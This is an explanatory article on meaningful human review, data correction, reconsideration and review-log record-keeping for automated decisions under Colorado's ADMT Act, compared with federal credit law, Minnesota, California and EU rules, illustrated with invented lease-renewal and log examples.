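In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates for sixteen occupations, using résumés of controlled quality and advice from a simulated AI that sometimes favoured one racial group. Without AI, or with an AI that showed no preference, participants chose candidates of all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased advice even though they rated it as poor or unimportant. A reviewer's sincere statement that an automated score played no part in a decision is therefore weak evidence that it had no influence.

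Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but less than the legal definitions imply. Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. All the radiologists were working in their own field and had the primary evidence, the image, in front of them.

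How much work an override takes also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues, 2025) reports a labelling experiment with 2,784 participants, some of whom had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an AI error. This requirement made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A deployer that demands a long justification for reversing a refusal but none for upholding it would create the same incentive. Colorado's August draft avoided this by requiring written reasons for either decision.

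More encouragingly, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving the same advice. Their three experiments in the Netherlands had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants may still have followed bad advice from either source. If the result holds more widely, a reviewer may be just as reluctant to contradict a respected colleague as to contradict an algorithm, which supports independence rules even where no software is involved.

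In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused staff to see some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could draw on the phone call and other records about the family, which made a strange score stand out.

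None of this research tested the kind of review Colorado requires. The participants were making first decisions, and no rejected person had written to them to explain what was wrong. A letter like the Denver applicant's should make an error much easier to find because it shows the reviewer where to look. It would help less with discrimination. A manager reviewing one woman's rejection may find nothing odd in her file even if the system rejects women far more often than equally qualified men, because that pattern appears only across many cases.

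### Green's critique and the replies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) makes the general case against relying on human overseers. Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. The evidence suggested that people can't do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he found, the policies gave false reassurance, which made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and for agencies and vendors to shift responsibility onto front-line staff.

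Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

The Allegheny study is evidence against a sweeping version of the first claim, since experienced staff with other information did catch many bad scores. But it doesn't justify a policy that merely adds a human reviewer. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reply differently in *Humans in the Loop*, arguing that people in such systems do more than correct errors. They may also give reasons, take responsibility or protect the dignity of the person concerned. Someone refused an apartment may value an answer from a manager who has read her letter, even if the decision doesn't change. On this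 view, lawmakers should decide which of these jobs they want a person to do and design the role accordingly.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, which concerns the EU's AI Act, Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives. Laux proposes building distrust into the oversight arrangements, for instance by making overseers justify their decisions and opening those decisions to outside scrutiny. Written reasons and accessible records serve that purpose, so a review log has some value even if one accepts most of Green's argument.

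Colorado's definition is more demanding than a simple requirement to involve a human, because it specifies the reviewer's powers, evidence and knowledge. But Green's worry has become more relevant there since the legislature replaced the 2024 law. It dropped the compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which were closer to institutional oversight than anything that remains. The Act's definition doesn't require a deployer to show that its reviewers find errors. A deployer could test this fairly cheaply by mixing old cases with known mistakes into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

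### Agreement, software checks and AI summaries

Suppose a reviewer at a lender handles sixty requests in a year, reads every file carefully and upholds every refusal. The Act lets the reviewer agree with the automated output, but not default to it. If the original decisions were sound, upholding all sixty may be right. The August draft treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, but a review without one may still be meaningful.

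The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, covered this in AI guidance it wrote before the 2025 reform. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as fully automated. Careful reviewers who usually agree with the system therefore need evidence of their assessment. Reasons that address the borrower's own argument and explain why it didn't change the result are good evidence. The lender could also ask a colleague to decide a sample of the same files without seeing the scores. If the colleague would have approved several of the loans that the reviewer refused, the review was probably less independent than it looked.

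A review that checks only whether the software ran correctly is harder to defend. The August draft accepted such a review in its store-card example, but the Act's definition has no exception to the duty to consider relevant, available primary evidence. If the shopper doesn't dispute the credit score, one can reasonably argue that the example still meets the definition, because with a fixed cut-off the score is the only relevant evidence and the reviewer did look at it.

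Checking only whether the software worked as designed fails when the software makes a prediction. In the draft's example, the software judged a tenant unlikely to pay, even though the tenant had always paid on time and had no rental violations. The reviewer suspected a malfunction, so the review had to include an audit of the system. If the company couldn't fix the system, the reviewer had to consider the tenant's evidence afresh. The draft didn't cover what happens if the audit finds nothing wrong. By the logic of the store-card example, the tenant would lose the lease because the software had worked as designed. The Act's definition supports a better approach, in which the reviewer still reads the payment records, because software that works as designed can be wrong about a particular tenant.

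Whether a reviewer may read an AI summary depends on the wording of the ban on automated help. The August draft prohibited help from ADMT, and the Act excludes from that term a tool used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. Under the draft, a reviewer could therefore use a summary to find the important pages in a 300-page file, or use software to translate an applicant's letter from Spanish. A tool that adds "high risk of non-payment" to its summary is no longer only summarising, because it has made an inference about the person. Staney describes the adopted ban as applying to AI, which would be broader if the rule itself uses that word, so deployers need to check the exact term.

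Even when a summary is permitted, the reviewer has to open the documents that matter, because the summary isn't primary evidence. If it leaves out the date of birth on the Denver court record, a reviewer who reads only the summary will uphold the refusal and may sincerely believe the evidence supports it. The company should keep the summary in the review file so that others can see what it omitted.

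The exclusion for drafting tools also makes it harder to tell whether a reviewer thought about a request. Case-specific written reasons are among the best evidence of this, but a language model can produce them in seconds from the file and the score. A regulator who suspects that a model wrote the reasons would have to compare them with other evidence, such as when the reviewer opened the court record and whether the text existed before then.

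## Correcting the data and deciding again

The right way to handle a request for review depends on what the person thinks went wrong. Kerry Thornhill's comment to the Attorney General, published by Contestability, gives the example of an employer that wants twelve months of relevant experience and rejects an applicant whose record shows four months. The applicant might say the record is wrong because she has two years of experience. She might accept the record but deny that it shows she can't do the job. Or she might object to the twelve-month rule itself.

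| Complaint | What she wants | What Colorado offers |
|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | An accurate record and a new decision | Data correction, then reconsideration |
| The data are right but the inference is wrong | A person to weigh other evidence | Human review, but no right to have the score corrected |
| The rule is wrong | A different rule | Human review of her own case, and perhaps a claim under another law |

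Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a reviewer would probably have to consider the consumer's own evidence if the system seemed to have used the wrong factors, lacked important information or handled an unusual case. The same would apply if the developer had not intended the system for that type of decision. Such a review might get this applicant an interview, but the employer could still apply the twelve-month rule to everyone else.

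She would need another law to challenge the rule itself. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law-firm blog, notes that the Colorado Act contains no separate ban on biased or unfair outcomes and leaves those to existing laws such as the state's Anti-Discrimination Act. If the twelve-month rule unlawfully excluded women returning from maternity leave, the employer and the software's developer could both be liable, each in proportion to its fault.

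### Facts and scores

The Colorado General Assembly limited correction to "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" personal data and excluded "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The exclusion is reasonable because a right to correct a score directly would amount to a right to demand a better one. The Denver applicant's 41 points, for example, are an estimate, and the property company has no true number to compare them with.

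The distinction is harder to apply when one system's score, or a person's, is the input to another system. In one of the August draft's examples, an employer's software recommends against promoting a developer because of her performance scores over six years and her result in a coding test. Suppose her record shows 2 out of 5 for one year. If her manager gave her that score and she thinks she deserved a 4, she is disputing an opinion, and the employer doesn't have to change the score. If the manager gave her a 4 and a clerk typed 2, the employer can find the mistake by looking at the manager's form. The item is still a score, but correcting it wouldn't change anyone's evaluation of her, so the exclusion shouldn't apply to the typing error.

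Credit scores are more difficult because the error may be in a file the deployer has never seen. Suppose a landlord's screening program rejects an applicant because of a credit score of 580, which a credit bureau calculated partly from a stranger's unpaid debt. The landlord's record is accurate in one sense, since the bureau did issue that score. The applicant has to persuade the bureau to remove the debt, get a new score and take it back to the landlord. The August draft gave people a right to reconsideration based on corrected data, but didn't say whether a new score based on another company's corrected file would qualify. It should, because otherwise the applicant could get the error fixed and still have no right to a new decision.

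Classifications raise a similar problem. The Act's definition of ADMT lists predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings and scores as possible outputs. Of these, the exclusion from correction mentions only predictions and scores. Suppose software classifies an applicant as unemployed because a data broker's file has a gap in it, but she has a job. The classification is an inference, but she can disprove it with a payslip. She has a good argument from the Act's wording that the deployer must correct it. The deployer might answer that the classification is an opinion or a prediction. The Act does not define "opinion", "prediction" or "protected evaluation".

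People may be able to see scores they can't correct. According to Crenshaw, the October draft repeated the exclusion but still required deployers to disclose a system's final score, ranking or other inference to anyone who asked for their data. Like AFSA, Crenshaw worried that people could use the scores to copy a model. The Chamber of Commerce wanted deployers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. The Denver applicant might then see only "public records", which wouldn't tell her that the program had attached another tenant's eviction to her name. Withholding the score would do less harm if she still received every individual input.

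### From access to correction

The Act is better read as giving consumers a right to request their data and correct inaccuracies, although its literal text entitles them only to "instructions" for doing so. The Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page describes it as a right, as did the August draft, and instructions for correcting data would be pointless if the deployer could ignore every correction. The procedural details below come from the August draft unless another source is cited.

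The right to correction also covers people whom Colorado's general privacy act leaves out. That act doesn't normally protect job applicants or employees, and it has an exception linked to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that the ADMT Act sets aside some of these exceptions, including the financial one, when someone asks for a correction. The provision mentions only correction, however, so a bank might argue that it can still refuse a request to see the data. The August draft gave access to any consumer with a right to correction.

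The deployer had to give the person every item of personal data used in the decision, including the inputs and the final output. It had to avoid incomprehensible internal codes and explain enough for an average person to decide whether to ask for a correction or a review. For example, if the lease software stored a tenant's history as "RV3", the company would have to say that this meant three rental violations.

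According to Crenshaw, when a deployer used data it didn't hold, the October draft's fifteen-day list of third parties also had to give the categories of data each one held and explain how consumers could exercise their rights with each. The Chamber thought this impossible for companies with many suppliers and wanted deployers to name only the company that gave them the data directly. That list would be much easier to produce, but it might not lead the consumer to the source of the error. If a data broker copied an eviction record wrongly from a court and sold it to a screening company, the landlord would name only the screening company, and the consumer would have to trace the error from there.

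The deployer could ask for documents if it needed them to judge whether an item of data was accurate. It had to explain why it needed them and could use them only for that purpose. If the item had not come directly from the consumer and the deployer had no documents to support it, the consumer's statement was enough to establish that it was wrong.

This rule would help the Denver applicant. The eviction record came from the screening program, so the property company would have to accept her statement that it isn't hers unless the company had evidence to support the record. Without the rule, she would have to prove that she had never been evicted, which is difficult because no court issues a certificate saying so.

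The draft didn't define documentation. If the screening company's report is enough, the rule will rarely help anyone, because a deployer that buys data will nearly always have a report containing the disputed item. The rule makes more sense if the deployer needs separate support, such as the court record with the tenant's date of birth. Someone could still falsely deny a real eviction, but a deployer that suspects this can look up the court record. The draft rule was based on an existing rule under Colorado's privacy act, so companies covered by that act may already have to follow the existing rule, whatever the adopted ADMT rules require.

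The deployer had to correct the item in its existing systems and, where possible, suspend the adverse decision until it had done so. The August draft didn't expressly require it to tell the supplier about the error. If the screening company sends the same eviction record again next month, the property company may overwrite its own correction. The property company can prevent this by marking the item as disputed and resolved, and by sending the correction to the screening company.

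The August draft said that people who correct their data "may" also use their right to reconsideration, so someone who asks only for a correction could end up with an accurate file and the same refusal. A deployer that receives a request only for correction should ask whether the person also wants a new decision. The draft required the deployer to send the person the result of any reconsideration.

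### The lease renewal in numbers

The August draft's lease-renewal example didn't include a scoring formula, so this one is invented. Each tenant starts with 100 points and loses 15 for every recorded violation. The company renews the lease if the score is at least 70.

The tenant's file shows three violations. The score is 100 − (3 × 15) = 55, so the company refuses to renew. Investigators had found the tenant not at fault for two of the violations. Without those two, the score is 100 − 15 = 85 and the tenant can stay. Removing only one violation would have given a score of exactly 70, which is also enough for renewal.

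The department's reason for not simply rerunning the software is that the software would still lack the investigators' findings. That holds for a program that can only read a list of reported violations. But under the invented rule, an employee could delete the two entries and recalculate the score. The tenant's right to insist on this depends on whether the entries were inaccurate. The company could say that its file correctly records three reports, but the tenant has the better argument if the software counts each report as a violation, because two of them weren't the tenant's.

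Correcting the data won't always change the result. If the file had shown five violations, the original score would have been 25. Clearing two would raise it to 55, and the company would still refuse. The company would have corrected the record and applied its rule properly, which is all that reconsideration required under the August draft. A human reviewer would also have to consider relevant evidence that isn't part of the invented rule, such as two years of rent paid on time.

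The draft defined reconsideration as repeating the decision-making process with correct data. If software alone made the original decision, the company could arguably let software make the new one too. The draft banned automated help in human review, but applying that ban to a rerun would make little sense. A tenant who wants a person to consider the case should therefore request human review as well as reconsideration, preferably in the same letter so that both 45-day periods start together.

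A rerun does have the advantage of applying the same rule to the tenant as to everyone else. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor called the human review requirement counterproductive for fair lending, presumably because reviewers with discretion may treat similar borrowers differently. That concern is reasonable when a reviewer makes an exception to a rule, but it is a poor reason to resist a data correction, because a lender that scores one borrower on a stranger's debts is already treating similar borrowers differently.

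Cost is also a weaker excuse for refusing reconsideration than for refusing a full review. The Act's phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable" seems to apply to both, though it doesn't limit data correction. Subtracting 15 from 100 costs almost nothing, and even a complex system can usually score one more person cheaply if the version that made the decision is still available.

### Which version to rerun

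The software may change between the refusal and the correction. Suppose an update to the lease program keeps the 15-point deduction but raises the pass mark to 90. With two violations removed, the tenant scores 85 under either version. The old version would renew the lease and the new one would refuse.

The old version is the better choice here. The tenant wants to know what the company would have decided with correct data, and it would have renewed the lease. If the company uses the new version, the tenant loses the home because of an error the company has admitted and a pass mark that didn't exist at the time. The August draft didn't address updates directly, but its wording about performing the process "again" with correct data suggests changing only the data.

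The company should also keep the tenant's other data as they stood on the original date. If it includes a violation recorded after the refusal and the tenant fails again, the new score doesn't show whether the first decision was right. To act on the later violation, the company should make a separate decision and send another notice.

The exception is when the old version was itself faulty. If a bug made the program count every violation twice, rerunning it would repeat the mistake, so the company should use a repaired version with the original pass mark. If it is unclear whether an update fixed an error or changed a policy, a person should compare the results from both versions and explain which one the company relied on.

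Under the Act, developers must tell deployers about updates likely to have a material effect on a system's outputs, including changes to its default settings. They must also keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years, and deployers may need to keep similar records. These records help identify the old version, but the Act doesn't require anyone to preserve a working copy. The old version may be hard to run again, since a developer that hosts its program online may replace it for every customer overnight.

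For a simple rule like the invented one, an employee can redo the calculation by hand from the changelog. That won't work for a machine-learning model with thousands of parameters. If a company can no longer run the old version, it could have a reviewer consider the tenant's evidence afresh, as the August draft required when a company couldn't repair its software. That would be better than running the current version and telling the tenant that the company had repeated the original process.

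Rankings create a further difficulty because one person's correction can change other people's positions. The August draft describes an employer that uses software to choose 10 people for interviews from 87 applicants. If one of the 77 rejected applicants corrects her employment history, the employer needs the other 86 applicants' data to find out where she would have ranked. If she moves from 30th to 8th, she should have had an interview and the person who came tenth should not have. The employer can interview her without taking anything away from that person, but only if the vacancy is still open.

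### Credit-report disputes

The Fair Credit Reporting Act has let Americans dispute computerised records about themselves for decades. A person who finds an error in a credit report can ask the credit bureau to reinvestigate it free of charge. The law also covers most tenant-screening reports, so the Denver applicant could dispute the eviction with the screening company as well as with the landlord.

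The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, a limit that Congress introduced in 1996. It can take up to 15 more if the consumer sends further relevant information during that time. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, it must notify the furnisher, the company that supplied the item, and pass on all the relevant information from the consumer. The furnisher investigates and reports back. If the item turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it and send the consumer the results. A consumer who still disagrees can add a short statement to the file.

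Under the federal law, an item that nobody can verify must be deleted. Colorado's August draft had a similar rule but was more generous to consumers. The federal law lets a disputed debt stay in the file if the furnisher verifies it, while the draft required a deployer to accept the consumer's word if it had no documentation for an item it got from elsewhere. The federal law does more to keep errors from coming back. A bureau can't restore a deleted item unless the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must tell the consumer when it restores one.

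The weak point has been how little of the consumer's explanation reaches the furnisher. The national bureaus send most disputes through an automated system called e-OSCAR, which summarizes each complaint in short codes. A consumer may write two pages explaining that a debt belongs to a cousin with the same name, and the lender receives a code meaning that the account isn't the consumer's. An employee compares the name and address on the dispute with those on the lender's record, finds that they match and confirms the debt. This check shows that the bureau copied the lender's record correctly, but the lender may have recorded the cousin's debt under the wrong person from the start. Since 2013 the system has also been able to send the consumer's documents, but they help only if someone at the lender reads them.

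A deployer could easily repeat this mistake when it handles requests for human review. A web form with a menu of reasons makes requests easier to sort, and the deployer may want to log those reasons as codes, but the reviewer still needs the person's own words and documents. If the Denver applicant's letter reaches the manager only as "disputes public record", the manager won't know that the program matched her with someone else who has the same surname.

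Federal law doesn't require a lender to reconsider a refusal, so a borrower who gets a credit bureau to delete a false debt has to apply again and may face a higher interest rate by then. Colorado's right to reconsideration is meant to reopen the original decision, which makes a correction much more useful to someone who has already lost a loan or a lease.

### Minnesota and Europe

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since 31 July 2025, links correction to reconsideration more directly. When a company's profiling (automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person) contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the person can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the personal data used. If the decision was based on inaccurate data, the person has a right to have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

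Where feasible, the company must also say what the person could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in future. Colorado's August draft didn't require this explanation. Under the invented lease rule, the landlord would tell the tenant that clearing even one of the three violations would have been enough.

Minnesota's law doesn't limit re-evaluation to what is commercially reasonable, but it doesn't require a person to do the re-evaluation, so a company could correct the data and rerun the software. The law also excludes people acting in an employment context, so a rejected job applicant in Minnesota would probably have to rely on other laws, while one in Colorado could use the ADMT Act.

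California treats correcting data and reconsidering a decision separately. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the state's privacy law includes a general right to correct personal information, but its ADMT regulations don't mention correction. The regulations do let people find out how the system processed their information and what output it produced. A Californian might use those details to find an error and the privacy law to correct it, but would need a human appeal to reopen the decision, if the business offers one.

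Article 16 of the GDPR, the right to rectification, lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. The lease tenant would have a strong case for completion, because a list of violations without the investigators' findings is incomplete even if every report on it is genuine. While the organisation checks a disputed item, the person can ask it to restrict its use of the data. After a correction, the organisation must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

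The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on profiling also take a broader view of scores than Colorado's Act, applying rectification to the score or profile itself as well as to the data behind it. Under the guidelines, though, a mistaken prediction isn't always inaccurate data. If a computer puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease and the patient never becomes ill, the classification isn't necessarily inaccurate. The patient may still be able to add a statement to the record, for example with the results of a more detailed examination.

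The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2017 in a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam in Ireland. It held that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that he couldn't use the right to rectification to replace wrong answers with right ones. A candidate could use it if the examiners had mixed up the scripts and recorded someone else's answers as his.

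Correcting a person's data doesn't by itself oblige a European organisation to decide again, and the right to contest a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR generally covers only fully automated decisions. If a manager really weighed the evidence before refusing a European tenant, the tenant could have the list of violations completed under Article 16, but would need another law or the landlord's agreement to have the refusal reversed.

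## What a review log records

In the lease-renewal case, the property company has to correct the tenant's file, recalculate the score and have a person review the refusal. If the tenant sues two years later, the company will need to show that it did all this. The evidence is usually in four separate records, which different people and machines create at different times.

### Four records and one case number

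| Record | Contents in the lease case | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| System log | The inputs, the score of 55, the time of the calculation and the software version | What did the software do? |
| Decision file | The tenant's data, the score as the leasing manager saw it, the manager's notes and the notice to the tenant | Why did the company refuse? |
| Review log | The dates of the request and the reply, the reviewer and the outcome | What happened to the request? |
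| Review file | The investigators' findings, the reviewer's notes, the written reasons and the reply | Why did the reviewer confirm or change the refusal? |

A company can have a thorough system log but no record of anyone asking for a review, and a review log won't help it prove which score the leasing manager originally saw. The company needs a shared case number to follow one case through all four records.

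The company should assign the case number when it makes the original decision, because the system log and the decision file exist before anyone asks for a review. Suppose a refusal to renew a lease is case LR-2027-0031. The company puts the number on the notice, so the tenant's request arrives with it, and the reviewer uses it to find the score and the first manager's notes. If the tenant asks for a data correction in March and a review in June, the company can log them as 0031-1 and 0031-2. A developer that keeps the system log on its own servers will probably have its own numbering, so the company also has to record the developer's reference. Names and apartment numbers make poor case numbers because two tenants can share a surname and one apartment will have several tenants over the years.

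Some government documents also use "review log" to mean a record of routine checks on an AI system's output. The State of Oregon's *Attachment F Human in the Loop Documentation* suggests keeping one, where appropriate, to track who checked the output and what content they checked, with a further process for auditing the log if necessary. Those checks happen before an agency uses the output, without anyone having disputed a decision. An organisation that says it keeps a review log may therefore mean one that contains no consumer requests.

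### The six items in Colorado's draft

The Colorado Act leaves deployers to work out which records are "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". The Colorado Department of Law was more specific in its August draft. Whenever a deployer conducted a meaningful human review, it had to keep a record of six things:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training
- timestamps for the review
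- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the consumer had sent
- the reviewer's access to information on the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output
- a written justification for doing so

Deployers need to check all six against the rules adopted in November, but they would need most of these records even if the Attorney General dropped the whole list. The Colorado General Assembly wrote the reviewer's authority, training, evidence and access to information into the Act's definition of a meaningful review, so a deployer that can't document them will struggle to show that it complied. The written justification helps show that the reviewer didn't default to the score. The timestamps are the only item with no counterpart in the definition, and the deployer needs them to show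 that it met the deadlines in the rules.

The draft's list leaves some gaps. "Review timestamps" could mean only the times when the reviewer opened and closed the file, but the ten-day and 45-day limits both run from the day the request arrives. The list also omits refused requests and the software version, which the Act gives as an example of a compliance record. Another part of the draft partly covers refusals by requiring a "documented belief" before a deployer can turn down a request as fraudulent or abusive.

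A less obvious problem is that the draft covered whether the reviewer changed the output, but the consumer cares about the decision. For example, the tenant with five violations had a corrected score of 55, which was still too low. A reviewer might accept that score as correct but renew the lease anyway because the tenant has paid two years of rent on time. A log with a single field would show "output approved" even though the lease was renewed. Separate fields for the output and the decision would avoid this. The decision field also needs an option for partial changes, such as a six-month renewal when the tenant wanted twelve.

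The most important gap in the draft is that the log would record what evidence was "available" to the reviewer, not whether the reviewer considered it. The Act requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence, but a company could comply with this item by listing documents that nobody opened.

### Record-keeping rules in California, Britain and the EU

California has required businesses to log consumers' privacy requests since 2020. Section 7101 of its privacy regulations requires a business to keep records of the requests and its responses for at least 24 months. The business may use a log or a ticketing system if each entry gives the date and nature of the request, how the consumer made it, the date and nature of the response, and the basis for any denial. Appeals against automated decisions presumably count as privacy requests, since the same regulations provide the right to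 appeal.

California's list covers refusals, which Colorado's draft left out, but not the reviewer's name, training or evidence. A business could fill in every field for an appeal that nobody with authority had looked at. The decision file should hold the other records the business will need when a consumer asks how the system was involved. As Zweifel-Keegan notes, the answer must cover the outcome, how the business used the output and how it will use the output in future decisions.

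The UK's Information Commissioner's Office advises organisations to record every decision an AI system makes, including whether the person asked for human intervention, expressed a view or contested the decision, and whether the organisation changed the decision as a result. This is broader than a review log, since most entries would be for people who never complained. The advice predates the 2025 reform and may have been updated since. Like Colorado's Act, the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating compliance, but it doesn't prescribe a log of requests.

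Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the system logs under their control for at least six months. The recorded events should help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. An employer could comply fully and still have no record of how it handled a rejected candidate's request for human review. The Act comes closest to requiring a record of human review for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, where the log must identify the people who verified the match.

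These duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and consumer credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, as part of its Digital Omnibus on AI. Deployers can find the date that now applies in the Act's current text.

### A complete entry and a poor one

The table below is an invented log entry for the lease-renewal case, using the scoring rule from earlier. The right-hand column shows what the same company might have written after a careless review. An empty cell in that column means the field was left blank in the log.

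| Field | Complete entry | Poor entry |
|---|---|---|
| Case | LR-2027-0031 | Unit 12 |
| Decision | Refusal to renew lease, 1 March 2027. Notice sent 10 March | |
| Software | Lease-renewal program, version 4.2. Score 55, pass mark 70 | |
| Request | 15 March, web form. Wants correction, reconsideration and human review | March |
| Objection | Investigators found tenant not at fault for two of three violations | |
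| Identity check | Passed 15 March, through tenant's existing account | |
| Acknowledgement | 18 March | |
| Refusal suspended | From 15 March until reply | |
| Reviewer | R-07, regional manager. Can reverse without approval. Trained 12 January 2027. No part in first decision | JP |
| Evidence considered | File items 1–6: three violation reports, two sets of findings, rent ledger for 24 months | |
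| System information | Manual for version 4.2, chapters on inputs and limitations, opened 12 April | |
| Data correction | 9 April. Violations counted: old value 3, new value 1. Reports V-118 and V-131 marked "not at fault" | |
| Recalculation | By hand. Old: 100 − (3 × 15) = 55. New: 100 − 15 = 85 | |
| Review | 12 April, 10:05 to 11:20 | 12 April |
| Result | Output modified. Refusal overridden, lease renewed | Reviewed, upheld |
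| Reasons | Program counted two reports as violations although investigators had cleared tenant. Rent on time in all 24 months | |
| Reply | 14 April, 30 days after receipt | |

This entry doesn't show whether JP had the power to reverse the refusal or had been the one who made it, though JP may have reviewed it carefully. It gives only "March" for the request and no reply date, so nobody can check compliance with the 45-day limit. If the tenant sues, the company will have to ask JP, who may have left or may not remember one apartment among hundreds.

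The old data value is easy to overlook. Correcting the tenant's file usually means overwriting the number of violations, in this case changing 3 to 1. Anyone who later opens the file will see one violation and a refusal that makes no sense, and the log entry may be the only record that still explains it. The company should mark the old value as superseded so that nobody copies it back into the program.

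The entry also records that the company recalculated the score by hand. Without that note, someone might later think the reviewer had consulted the program for advice, which the draft banned.

An entry for an unsuccessful request can be just as informative. For a tenant with five violations, it might read: "Cleared two of five. Score rises from 25 to 55, still below 70. Rent late in 9 of 24 months. Refusal upheld." A tenant who disagrees can see which findings to dispute.

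Seventeen fields are a lot for a small landlord, but the software can fill in many of them, and others are the same for every case. The landlord can record a reviewer's authority and training once in a staff list and refer to that list in the log. The log should refer to documents in the review file rather than reproduce them, to keep it readable and limit the personal data in it.

### Making later changes visible

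A company under investigation may be tempted to falsify its log. If a review took 52 days and someone changes the entry to 45, an ordinary spreadsheet may keep no record of the change.

Hashing is a common way to expose such edits. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly produces a different one. A tamper-evident log links its entries through their hashes:

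1. The software calculates a hash of the first entry and stores it.
2. When the reviewer adds a second entry, the software joins its text to the first hash and calculates a new hash from both.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each hash depends on all the entries before it.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

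In symbols, h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1)), where H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash stored with entry n.

A simplified example shows why editing one entry also changes the hashes of later entries. In this example, each entry contains only the number of days a review took, and the first three entries are 52, 38 and 41. Each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the number of days and dividing by 101. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

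| Entry | Original days | Original hash | Days after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 38 | 93 | 38 | 72 |
| 3 | 41 | 17 | 41 | 55 |

Nobody changed the second and third entries, but their hashes no longer match. The toy function can easily miss a change, since an entry of 153 days would give the same first hash as one of 52. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which finding a second text with the same hash is infeasible.

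Someone who controls the whole log can still change the first entry and recalculate every hash after it. To make such changes detectable, the company has to regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. If the auditor received the hash 17 in April, it will notice in June if the hash for the same point in the log is now 55. The auditor can also detect that entries were deleted from the end of the log, provided the company logged them before it last sent a hash.

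When a log entry contains an honest mistake, the company should add a new entry that identifies the error and leave the original in place, so that a reader can see both.

None of this shows that an entry was true when someone wrote it. A reviewer who never opened the rent ledger can write that she considered it, and the chain will preserve the false statement. The chain also doesn't reveal requests that nobody logged. To find those, an auditor would have to compare the log with the web form's records, the post book and the company's email.

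Neither the Colorado Act nor the August draft required hashing, and a landlord with three requests a year has little need for special software. Emailing a copy of the log to an outside accountant every month would give much of the same protection, but it would share more personal data than sending a hash.

### Retention periods

| Rule | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado ADMT Act, deployers | Records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance | At least 3 years after the decision |
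| Colorado ADMT Act, developers | Version identifiers, changelogs and notices of updates | At least 3 years after creating the record |
| Colorado employment law | Personnel and hiring records | At least 5 years |
| Federal credit rules (Regulation B) | Consumer credit applications and related records | 25 months after telling the applicant the decision |
| California privacy regulations | Consumers' requests and the responses | At least 24 months |
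| California employment regulations | Personnel records, including data from automated decision systems | At least 4 years |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months |
| GDPR and its British version | Any personal data | No longer than necessary for the purpose |

Colorado's ADMT Act sets a minimum retention period of three years, but any longer period in state or federal law applies instead. A 2023 Colorado law requires employers to keep hiring records, probably including a rejected candidate's request for review, for five years. An employer that automatically deletes all its records after three years could therefore meet the ADMT Act's basic period but break the employment law.

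The Act counts the three years from the original decision, although the review happens later. The company refused to renew the lease on 1 March 2027, so it could delete its records on 1 March 2030. Claims under the state's consumer-protection act can generally start up to three years after the violation, or later if the consumer couldn't reasonably have discovered it sooner. If the company had never answered the tenant's request, the draft's deadline would have passed on 29 April 2027, and a claim might still be possible eight weeks after the company had deleted its records. Counting from the reply, or from its due date if there was none, would be safer.

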